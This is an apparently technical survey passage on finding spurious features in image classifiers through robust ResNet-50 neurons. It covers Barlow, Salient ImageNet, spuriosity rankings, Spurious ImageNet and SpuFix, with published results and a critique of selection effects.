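Someone who suspects a particular feature doesn't have to wait for such a study, because the linear-classifier test needs only a few hundred photographs. To test for the feeder, these should include feeders without hummingbirds and hummingbirds without feeders. Otherwise the classifier could score well by detecting the bird, the same problem CKA has with ears and tails.

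## Using a robust model's neurons to describe a standard model's errors

A robust model can be useful even if the deployed model has no matching features. If a neuron in the robust model responds to bird feeders, its activation can be used to sort photographs into those with a feeder and those without. Researchers can then compare the deployed model's error rates on the two groups. Because the robust model only labels the photographs, this use needs only a version of the first of the four premises, that people correctly identify what the neuron responds to.

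### Grouping a standard model's errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a tool built on this idea. Barlow runs images through a robust ResNet-50, trained with ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm, and records the 2,048 neural features of each image. It also records whether the inspected model, which need not be robust, classified the image correctly. The paper treats the features as attributes of the images, whether or not the inspected model represents them.

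To find features that predict errors, Barlow then ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reduces the uncertainty about whether the model got an image wrong. It keeps the top 20 and uses them to fit a decision tree of at most three levels. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, so every branch ends in a group of images that a person can describe in a few words, such as "purses with no visible buckle".

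Each group has an error rate, which is the share of its images that the model misclassifies, and an error coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. Both matter because a group of three misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but contains very few of the errors. Barlow can start from all images labelled "purse" to find purses that the model fails to recognize, or from all images that the model classifies as a purse to find false positives.

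Barlow shows what a neuron responds to by displaying the six photographs that activate it most, each with a heatmap and a *feature attack*, which is a feature visualization that starts from the photograph. The table gives six groups that Singla and colleagues found in the errors of a standard ResNet-50, using one split per class. The group sizes and the last column are calculated from their published error rates and coverages.

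| Class | Images in the group | Share of the class | Error rate in the group | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | Little sign of a buckle | 47% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Hog | Little sign of a pinkish animal | 38% | 68.4% | 11.5% |
| Baseball | Little sign of stitching | 34% | 30.3% | 0.5% |
| Monastery | Little sign of greenery | 22% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Tiger cat | Little sign of a face in close-up | 25% | 87.5% | 36.9% |
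| Maillot (a tight one-piece garment) | Strong sign of water | 42% | 75.6% | 58.9% |

The standard model misses most hogs that aren't pink, so an engineer might improve it by adding photographs of dark hogs. These differences are probably not due to chance, even though Barlow picks the best of 2,048 neurons. With about 1,300 purse images, the 21-point gap for buckles is roughly eight standard errors. Smaller gaps deserve more suspicion because the algorithm measures error rates on the same images it used to choose the split. Those images came from ImageNet's training set, which has far more photographs per class than the validation set, so the groups describe errors on pictures the model had already trained on.

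Singla and colleagues counted the classes in which a tree's main group had an error rate at least 10 points above the average and contained at least 20% of the errors. With one split, the standard model had such a group in 59.6% of classes when they grouped images by label and 21.1% when they grouped them by prediction. Three-level trees raised these figures to 90.0% and 64.9%. For a robust ResNet-50's errors, one split was enough in 97.7% and 78.7% of classes. The paper's main score averages the error rates of a tree's groups, weighted by each group's share of the errors. By this score, the robust model's errors were easier to describe even where the two models had similar error rates. Some of the standard model's errors therefore probably depend on things that the robust neurons don't measure.

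The features that define Barlow's groups are also only correlated with errors. A purse with no visible buckle may be a soft cloth bag or may face away from the camera, and either could be the real cause of the error. Singla and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, and say they would be especially valuable when using robust features to debug non-robust models.

The labels depend on people interpreting the neurons correctly. In a crowdsourcing study of 1,200 visualizations, workers gave more than 800 an average rating above 3 out of 5 for both ease of description and confidence. But confident workers did not always agree. They found one neuron for the class "scuba diver" easy to describe, but their descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". In a smaller study, 14 machine learning practitioners each examined two sets of errors.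 All of them could describe the features in at least one set, and ten could do so in both, but the errors came from a robust model.

### Sorting neurons into object and background

Barlow needs errors to work with. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, point out that a model could classify every image of a class correctly by using the background, and Barlow would then find nothing. They therefore start from what matters to the robust model. The importance of neuron *j* for class *k* is

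$$I_{kj}=w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_{kj},$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight of neuron *j* in the class score and $\bar\phi_{kj}$ is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the robust model assigns to class *k*. The importance is thus the neuron's average contribution to the class score.

Singla and Feizi used a robust ResNet-50 with ε = 3 and selected 232 ImageNet classes, mostly those on which a standard or robust ResNet-50 was most or least accurate. They took the five most important neurons for each class, giving 1,160 neuron-class pairs. Five crowd workers judged each pair, using the five images that most activated the neuron, their heatmaps and their feature attacks. The workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called the feature *core* if most workers chose the main object and *spurious* otherwise.

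The workers marked 160 pairs as spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they marked all five neurons as spurious. The result depends on the wording of the question. In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog is still recognizable without them. The final version asked whether the feature was part of the object.

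Singla and Feizi then extended these judgments to the 65 training images of each pair's class that most activated its neuron, about 5% of the class. To make each heatmap, they took the neuron's grid of responses from the layer before the neural features, scaled it to between 0 and 1, and enlarged it to cover the image. The network averages this same grid to get the neuron's activation. Workers compared the five highest and five lowest images among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95%, most workers said that the heatmaps in both sets marked the same thing. A label based on five images therefore usually holds for all 65, but the check did not cover images that activate the neuron weakly.

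Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, ran a stricter check by comparing robust neurons' heatmaps with outlines drawn by people. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with outlines of the whole object and of 18 attributes such as beaks, manes and floppy ears. For each attribute, they found the neuron in a robust ResNet-50 whose heatmaps best matched the outlines on the ten training images that activated it most, then tested that neuron on new images.

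Moayeri and colleagues measured the match as the area shared by the heatmap and outline, divided by the area that either covers. The average was above 0.5 for the pairs of class and attribute they considered. Two regions of equal size reach 0.5 when they share two-thirds of their area, so these neurons locate the attribute reasonably well but not precisely. The paper reports this success for only some pairs, and the method picks the best of 2,048 neurons for each attribute. A neuron chosen instead for its importance to a class may be harder to interpret.

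### Adding noise to the marked regions

With the regions marked, Singla and Feizi could test standard models. They added random noise to each image *x* in proportion to the heatmap *m*:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m),$$

where *z* is a separate standard normal value for every colour value and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Most of their examples use σ = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the content recognizable to people. They chose noise over black patches to avoid the problem that led Shah and colleagues to retrain their networks on masked images.

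A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the training images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise in either of the two spurious regions, which show things such as water, lowered accuracy by 41.5 or 46.2 points. Noise in any of the three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region did.

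Background regions tend to be larger, though, so the same σ puts more total noise into them. Singla and Feizi also raised σ for the core regions until the noise had about the same ℓ2 size in both. The table compares one spurious and one core region in seven of the 15 classes for which they published details.

| Class | Drop, spurious region, σ = 0.25 | Drop, core region, σ = 0.25 | Drop, core region, equal total noise |
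|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar. In 11 of the 15 classes, including the drake, the spurious region still caused the larger drop. But the two regions caused about equal drops for the bulbul, and the order reversed for the house finch, coucal and jacamar. The adjusted comparison has the opposite bias, since putting the same total noise into a smaller region makes the noise stronger at each pixel. For the house finch, the noise in the core region had to be raised to σ = 0.40. The drake result is the same in both comparisons, but the house finch result depends on which one is used.

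The drop in accuracy also varied greatly between spurious features. Noise in one region lowered accuracy for "sandbar" by 60 points. For "bullet train", noise in the region of the robust model's most important neuron lowered it by 1.5 points, or one image out of 65. The standard model may not rely on that feature, although a model can rely on a region and still classify images correctly when the noise there is mild.

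The test measures the deployed model's own output, but a drop in accuracy can have other causes. Noise adds a texture that may activate features unrelated to water, and standard networks are fragile under many small changes. A drop also shows only that the model is sensitive to the region. A model that fails to recognize a duck on noisy water may not label a photograph of empty water "drake", and testing for that second error requires images that show the spurious feature without the object.

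Singla and Feizi also compared the average effect of noise in core and spurious regions for four standard models: ResNet-50, a wider version of it and two EfficientNets. The drops were similar for both kinds of region at every noise level. They concluded that these models do not distinguish between the two.

### A revised noise test

That conclusion did not hold up in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), which extended the annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, giving 5,000 pairs of a neuron and a class. Workers marked 630 pairs as spurious, across 357 classes. This time the workers checked whether each label held for 260 images. It did for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so the "spurious" labels are less reliable.

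The larger study found three faults in the first comparison. It had tested core and spurious regions on different sets of images, the spurious heatmaps were less accurate, and the two kinds of heatmap often overlapped. In the new version, Singla and colleagues merged the core heatmaps for each image and enlarged the result to cover more of the object. They then added noise either inside this region or everywhere outside it, using the same images both times. Their measure is *relative core sensitivity*,

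$$\text{RCS}=\frac{a_{\text{out}}-a_{\text{in}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},$$

where $a_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy with noise outside the core region, $a_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy with noise inside it, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, which makes it easier to compare models that differ in their general resistance to noise. A standard ResNet-50 scored 84.5% with noise outside and 57.6% with noise inside, so its RCS is 0.46.

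All 42 models had a positive RCS, meaning that noise on the object did more harm than noise around it. For the ResNet-50, noise on the object caused a drop of 34.6 points, and noise around it caused a drop of 7.8. The earlier finding of no difference was therefore probably due largely to how the first test chose its images and regions. Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar test using outlines drawn by hand, without a robust model, and also found that models are more sensitive to the object on average. Ships were an exception in many models.

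However, the revised test adds noise to everything outside the object, including plain background that no model uses, so it no longer isolates features such as the water around a drake or the food on a plate. A model could have a high RCS and still depend heavily on one spurious feature in a few classes.

A robust ResNet-50 with ε = 1 had an RCS of 0.48, about the same as the standard one, while the version with ε = 3 had an RCS of 0.31. Barlow and Salient ImageNet used ε = 3. If that network depends more on surroundings than a standard network does, a list of features ranked by their importance to it will probably include background features that matter less to the deployed model.

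Singla and colleagues went on to use the heatmaps in training. *Core risk minimization* trains a network to classify images correctly despite noise outside the core region:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta,\;x+z\odot(1-c),\;y)\big],$$

where *c* is the core heatmap and *z* is now noise with standard deviation σ. In practice, they left the noise out of randomly chosen batches and added a penalty on gradients outside the core region. For ResNet-50 networks with no adversarial training, accuracy under noise outside the core region rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%.

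The robust model's heatmaps thus contained information that improved a non-robust model. Part of the gain could be general resistance to noise, since training and testing used the same kind of noise. But accuracy with noise inside the core region fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, which general resistance would not explain.

### Sorting photographs instead of altering them

The noise test has further weaknesses. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, object that noisy images are unlike anything a model meets in use and that the results change with the strength and type of noise. Some models also train on noisy images, which makes them look less dependent on whatever region the noise covers. Their alternative uses only ordinary photographs. They take the robust neurons that workers marked as spurious for a class and rank the images of that class by how strongly these neurons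 respond. The *spuriosity* of image *x* for class *k* is

$$s_k(x)=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{j\in S_k}\frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious neurons for the class, and $\mu_{jk}$ and $\sigma_{jk}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron *j*'s activation over the class. If a class has two such neurons and an image is two standard deviations above average on one and one above average on the other, its spuriosity is 1.5. Among otters, the top images show rippling water and the bottom ones show otters on land.

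The *spurious gap* is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. Wang and colleagues measured it for 89 models on the 357 classes with a spurious feature. Every model did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points on average. This is the broadest evidence that features found in one robust network are associated with differences in standard models' accuracy.

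The gap's variance was about three times as large between classes as between models. Across pairs of models, the correlation between their gaps for each class averaged 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that spurious features come mainly from the training data and much less from the training method, which would justify using a single robust model to find them for all the others.

The correlation probably overestimates how much models share their reliance on these features. All 89 models were tested on the same 20 images per class, and some photographs are hard for any classifier. An otter on land might also be small, half hidden or badly lit. If the ten low-ranked images of a class include several like this, every model will show a gap, whether or not it relies on the water. Even a random split of the images would give correlated gaps, so it would be a useful baseline for the 0.69.

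CLIP ranks near the bottom on one test and near the top on another, although both tests got their labels from the same kind of robust neurons. In the noise test, CLIP was among the models most sensitive to noise outside the core region when it classified ImageNet photographs by matching them to text descriptions, with no training on ImageNet labels. A CLIP transformer had the lowest RCS of all 42 models, at 0.12. In the ranking study, CLIP did unusually well on images without the spurious features, given its accuracy on images with them. The ranking study's photographs are closer to what a deployed model receives than images with added noise are, so the ranking is better evidence about CLIP's errors in use.

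In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious feature was present. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower on images that show a lot of the car's body than on those that show little of it. The car body co-occurs with wheels, but it is also a core feature of several car classes, so it can lead a model to predict one of those instead. Many of these errors are arguably faults in the labels, because the model may be correctly naming another object in the image. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

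Wang and colleagues also used the rankings to retrain only the final layer of five networks, including standard and self-supervised ones, on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. The spurious gap fell below 5 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. The robust model's labels therefore identify photographs that affect other networks in a specific way, although Wang and colleagues used the same neurons to choose the training images and to define success.

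### What the labels miss

All these methods can find only features that a robust neuron represents. Salient ImageNet and its extensions examine only the five neurons, out of 2,048, that matter most to the robust model. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, which suggests that there are many more at lower ranks. The crowd workers would never see a feature that is important to the deployed model but ranks twentieth in the proxy.

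Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses patterns that other models respond to but the robust one does not. They argue that these are mainly adversarial patterns with no meaning to people, which "arguably *should* be overlooked". This argument is hasty, because Springer and colleagues found evidence of non-robust features that respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of whiskers, and a robust network may also ignore details that people would recognize. Barlow's weaker results on the standard model's errors also suggest that the robust model misses some meaningful patterns. People could look for a common feature among the errors that none of Barlow's groups explain, which would give some idea of what the robust neurons leave out.

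The method extends to new datasets with little extra training. Wang and colleagues kept the ImageNet-trained robust ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a new final layer for each task. On Waterbirds, a benchmark designed so that bird types correlate with backgrounds, they found neurons that respond only to the background. On a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, they found neurons that respond to faces instead of hair, and the highest- and lowest-ranked images differed by race. A classifier trained on these portraits might therefore fail on blond people with brown skin. But these neurons were important to a final layer trained on the robust network, so a standard model trained on the portraits would need its own test.

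It is also unclear how much of this depends on having a robust model. Once a person has named a feature, such as "bird feeder", a vision-language model like CLIP can rank photographs by their similarity to those words. Wang and colleagues propose automating their method this way but do not test it. Someone would have to think of the feeder first, whereas inspecting a robust model's neurons can reveal it to people who hadn't thought of it. RIVAL10 could be used to compare the labels directly. One could repeat the matching of neurons to outlines with a standard ResNet-50, rank the same photographs with CLIP, and check whether the robust neurons, the standard neurons or CLIP best identify the images that contain a beak or a mane.

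## Testing whether spurious features found in a robust model mislead standard ones

The noise tests and rankings use photographs that contain the object, so they don't show whether a standard model would label a feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with photographs that contain a spurious feature but no object of the class. Their test is the most direct one published of premises 3 and 4, that the deployed model relies on a feature found in the proxy and makes the same errors because of it.

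### Harmful spurious features

They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it makes a model predict a class when the image contains no object of that class. Many spurious features are not harmful. For example, water can make a model more confident in "drake" without making it label every empty pond "drake".

Harmful features come in two forms. In a *spurious class extension*, the model applies a label to images outside the class, such as "hummingbird" to a feeder with no bird. Ordinary test accuracy is unlikely to reveal this error, because feeders appear only in the hummingbird photographs of the training set, and the test photographs are similar. In a *spurious shared feature*, a feature appears in two classes but more often in one. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, and a model that links them to fireboats will mislabel many fountains. The feeder has both effects.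 Bees are also an ImageNet class, yet four networks labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

### Splitting a class score into components

Singla and Feizi examined single neurons, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues look for combinations of neurons. For an image *x* and class *k*, they list what each neuron adds to the class score:

$$\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x),$$

where $w_k$ holds the class's weights, $\phi(x)$ holds the neural features and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to these lists for all training images of the class. The directions are the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of

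$$C_k=\sum_{s\in I_k}\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)^{\top},$$

where $I_k$ indexes the training images of the class and $\bar\psi_k$ is their average list. The contribution of component *l* to the class score is

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(\psi_{kj}(x)-\bar\psi_{kj}\big).$$

Here *j* runs over the neurons. The first factor is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, and the second measures how far the image departs from the class average along $v_l$. The contributions of all components add up to the class score, apart from a constant. This method is called *neural PCA*.

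Suppose a class has two neurons, and a photograph raises their contributions by 2 and 1 above the class average. If the components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the first adds 1.4 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.8 to the score and the second adds 0.2 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1) = 0.2. The total is 3, the same as the sum over neurons.

A feeder that appears in only some hummingbird photographs makes the neurons' contributions vary, so it can produce its own component. The components are also perpendicular to each other, which helps them pick out different groups of photographs. The most important neurons, by contrast, often respond to nearly the same photographs. For the class "badger", three of the top five neurons in Singla and Feizi's robust network had the same five top images.

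A search can miss a spurious feature that the proxy itself relies on, even if the proxy and the deployed model do not differ. Singla and Feizi's search of neurons did not find the feeder, although photographs of feeders and red flowers also mislead their robust network. The search also reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later tested.

### From components to 322 features

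To visualize a component, they start from a uniform grey image *g* and look for the change that raises the component most:

$$z_l^{(k)}=g+\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|\delta\|_2\le 30}\;\alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta).$$

A budget of 30, if spread evenly, lets each colour value change by about 20 brightness steps. The budget was kept small because larger ones tend to produce exaggerated patterns.

They made these images for the 128 highest-variance components of each class, then kept the ten whose images the robust network assigned to the class most confidently. The optimization raises only one component of the class score, so high confidence suggests that this component alone can trigger the prediction.

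A machine learning researcher then looked at the ten components of every class. For each component, the researcher saw the visualization, the five training photographs with the highest values of $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps for all six images. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the visualization mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The researcher spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

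Neuhaus and colleagues also provide some evidence for the first premise, that the explanation is faithful to the robust model. Without using any network to select the images, they collected ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The sample is small, but it shows that these three visualizations identified real errors that the robust network makes.

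In a related check, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used a diffusion model to edit photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to raise a "great white shark" component. The edits changed the surface of the water and added no part of a shark, but the prediction became "great white shark" even though the boat and the alligator remained visible.

### Photographs of feeders without hummingbirds

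To test other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called *Spurious ImageNet*. They chose 100 of the 322 features, one per class, and searched the 9 million photographs in OpenImages. For each feature, they ranked photographs by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and kept 75 in which two people agreed that the feature was present and the class object was absent. They also required at least two of four networks to predict the class. The four were the robust ResNet-50 and three non-robust networks, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B.

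The score for each class is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of the class gets a higher predicted probability for that class than a randomly chosen photograph of the feature alone. For hummingbirds, a score of 1 means every photograph of a hummingbird ranks above every photograph of a feeder alone, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The table gives the average over 100 classes. ImageNet-1k is the usual 1,000-class dataset, and ImageNet-21k is a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

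| Network | Training data | Accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the proxy) | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Singla and Feizi's) | ImageNet-1k | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
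| EfficientNetV2-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.8% | 0.893 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 88.6% | 0.921 |

In the main comparison, the standard networks trained only on ImageNet-1k score from 0.803 to 0.882. The longer list in the appendix extends the range down to 0.748, for the ResNet-101. None of the networks scores close to 1. The VOLO-D5 classifies 87% of ordinary test images correctly, but it still ranks the feature-only photograph above the real object in about 12% of comparisons.

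Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, because features found in one network mislead many others. Pre-training results support this. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards distinguishing them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910. The score was even higher, 0.943, before fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes.

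*Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position that used no robust network, also suggests that spurious features come from the data. It removed the objects from ImageNet validation photographs and filled in the gaps. A standard ConvNeXt tended to keep more of its accuracy in classes whose objects are usually small or off-centre. The hockey puck in Spurious ImageNet is an extreme example. It is often too small to see in the training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues report that every photograph showing the spurious feature without a puck is classified as "puck".

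The photographs make the shortcut available, but how much a network uses it also depends on its architecture and training. The robust and standard ResNet-50 networks learned from the same 1,000-class dataset but differ by 0.22, while the standard ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ by 0.10.

### How much the proxy exaggerates

An average AUC of 0.630 means that the robust network ranks an image of the spurious feature without the object above an image of the object in 37% of comparisons, compared with 15% for the standard ResNet-50. For flagpoles its AUC is 0.279, so it usually gives a flag without a pole a higher probability of "flagpole" than a photograph of a flagpole. The choice of test images doesn't fully explain this weakness, because the second robust network was not used to choose them and scored only 0.651.

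The standard ResNet-50 rules out architecture as the reason for the gap, but the two networks still differ in accuracy by 24 points. This difference can affect the AUC, which depends on both groups of photographs. Suppose two networks both give every feeder a hummingbird probability of 0.3. If one gives 95% of real hummingbirds a higher probability and the other only 65%, their AUCs are 0.95 and 0.65, although they respond to feeders identically. A robust network that often fails to recognize hummingbirds will therefore get a low AUC even if it doesn't rely on feeders unusually heavily. Comparing it with a standard network of 57% accuracy, such as one stopped early in training, would help separate the effect of low accuracy from that of reliance on feeders. Adversarial training may also directly increase reliance on some spurious features.

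Counting errors avoids this problem. For each of six classes, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, measured how often four networks wrongly assigned Spurious ImageNet photographs to that class. The networks were the robust ResNet-50, a ViT-B and two standard ResNet-50s from the PyTorch library with different trained weights.

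| Class (feature shown) | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50, version 1 | Standard ResNet-50, version 2 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder, red flowers) | 93.3% | 60.0% | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 98.7% | 73.3% | 89.3% | 82.7% |
| Fireboat (water jet) | 64.0% | 66.7% | 68.0% | 45.3% |
| Gondola (house, river) | 98.7% | 49.3% | 73.3% | 50.7% |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 100% | 94.7% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
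| Koala (plants, trees) | 48.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 65.3% | 69.3% | 58.0% |

The robust network makes more of these errors on average, but the difference varies greatly by class. It makes about 1.6 to 2.8 times as many as the standard ResNet-50 networks for hummingbirds, but no more than they do for fireboats and koalas. Therefore, no single factor can correct severity estimates from the proxy.

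The error rates of the two standard ResNet-50 networks differ by 12 points per class on average, while the robust network's differ from theirs by 17 to 19 points. So on these six classes, the robust network is a somewhat worse guide to a standard ResNet-50's error rates than another standard ResNet-50 is. Six classes are too few to say whether this holds for the other 94.

A model can also have a high AUC but make frequent errors. One ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill. Its AUC was high because it was more confident about the real quills. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model would need the error rate as well as the AUC.

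The hummingbird photographs also show how easily people can name a feature too narrowly. The visualization looks like a feeder, but it includes shapes that resemble red flowers, which hummingbird feeders imitate. Many of the photographs the component retrieved show red flowers and no feeder. When MaungMaung and colleagues recoloured a red flower that a network had labelled "hummingbird", the prediction changed. But when they transferred the flower's style to a backpack, the network did not label it "hummingbird". An engineer who tested only photographs of feeders might underestimate the problem.

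### What the choice of images hides

Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph only if two of four networks predict the class, so every photograph in it misled at least one standard network before the test began. The dataset can therefore show that standard models make an error, but not how often the proxy's findings fail to transfer.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose feeders mislead the robust network 60% of the time and each of the three standard networks 20% of the time, independently of one another. The two-of-four rule would keep about a third of the photographs. Of those kept, 88% would mislead the robust network and 44% would mislead any given standard one, more than twice its true rate. Ranking the photographs by the robust network's component would raise that network's error rate further.

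Standard networks outside the group of four are a fairer test. They score about the same as close relatives inside it (0.803 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.802 for ConvNeXt-B), so the filter doesn't seem to penalize the three selecting networks much more than others of the same design. But related networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the filter may have raised the error rates of both the selecting networks and their relatives.

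The choice of features is a second filter. The dataset has one feature per class, which limits it to 233 features, and Neuhaus and colleagues included 100. They do not explain why they left out the other 133 classes. If a feature misled only the robust network, hardly any photographs could pass the two-of-four rule, so such false alarms would tend to be left out of the dataset without being recorded. They write that most of the 322 features they found generalize to a wide range of classifiers, but the dataset tests only 31% of them.

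They chose the illustrated examples by a stricter rule. From the 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust network assigned to a class, they kept those that all three standard networks also assigned to that class and that did not show the class object. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" (12%) and 179 for "freight car" (29%). These percentages are not transfer rates, because the discarded photographs include some that do show a hummingbird or a freight car. Recording the two reasons for rejection separately would have given the transfer rates.

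*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), later work by three of the four researchers, shows how to measure transfer without this problem. It searched a web-scale collection for photographs that made one vision-language model report an absent object, and only then tested those photographs on other models. Between 9% and 67% of the photographs misled the second model, depending on the pair. The same procedure, with a robust proxy as the first model and a standard classifier as the second, would give a false-alarm rate for the proxy.

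Testing on generated images is another way to avoid selecting photographs based on the networks' answers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes an AUC test of a standard ResNet-50's "ox" score that uses feature-only images from a text-to-image model. The prompts determine the test set, but generated images may differ from those a deployed model receives.

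None of these changes would reveal misses, because every feature in Spurious ImageNet came from the robust network.

### Removing a proxy's feature from another model

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried to remove the features they found. Their method, *SpuFix*, subtracts the positive part of each component marked as spurious:

$$f_k^{\,\text{new}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\ \text{marked}}\big[\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\big]_{+},$$

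where the sum runs over the components marked for the class, and $[a]_+$ is *a* if *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. If the feeder component adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix takes those 3 away. If it lowers the score, SpuFix leaves it alone.

Another network has different neurons, so SpuFix first has to find the matching direction. It runs the training images of the class through both networks and looks for the direction *b* in the second one that varies most closely with the robust network's component:

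$$b_l^{(k)}=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|b\|_2=1}\sum_{s\in I_k}\big\langle b,\;\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big\rangle\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s).$$

The tilde marks the second network's values, and the sum is proportional to a covariance. To compute the solution, one subtracts the class average from the second network's values for each hummingbird photograph, multiplies the difference by the robust network's feeder value, adds up the results and scales the total to length 1. This gives a direction with large entries for neurons that tend to contribute more when the feeder value is high. SpuFix then removes the positive contribution along this direction, without new labels or retraining.

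The last column below gives the share of the distance to a perfect score that SpuFix closes.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the proxy) | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Singla and Feizi's) | 0.651 | 0.764 | 32% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
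| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 6% |
| BEiT-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 8% |

SpuFix lowers accuracy on ordinary test images by about 0.6 points for the robust networks and hardly changes it for the standard ones in the table. It also cut the robust network's errors from 21 to 7 on the 30 photographs that no network had chosen. Neuhaus and colleagues report this check only for the robust network. Running a standard ResNet-50 on the same photographs would take seconds and give a first error rate free of the selection effect.

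The gains in standard networks are small even relative to the room for improvement. These networks may depend less on the spurious features, or SpuFix may find only part of what they depend on. SpuFix learns the direction from hummingbird photographs, in which feeders may appear with hovering birds and blurred backgrounds, and covariance can't separate things that occur together. A standard network may also respond to a feeder's fine texture, which the robust network doesn't use, and store that information in other directions.

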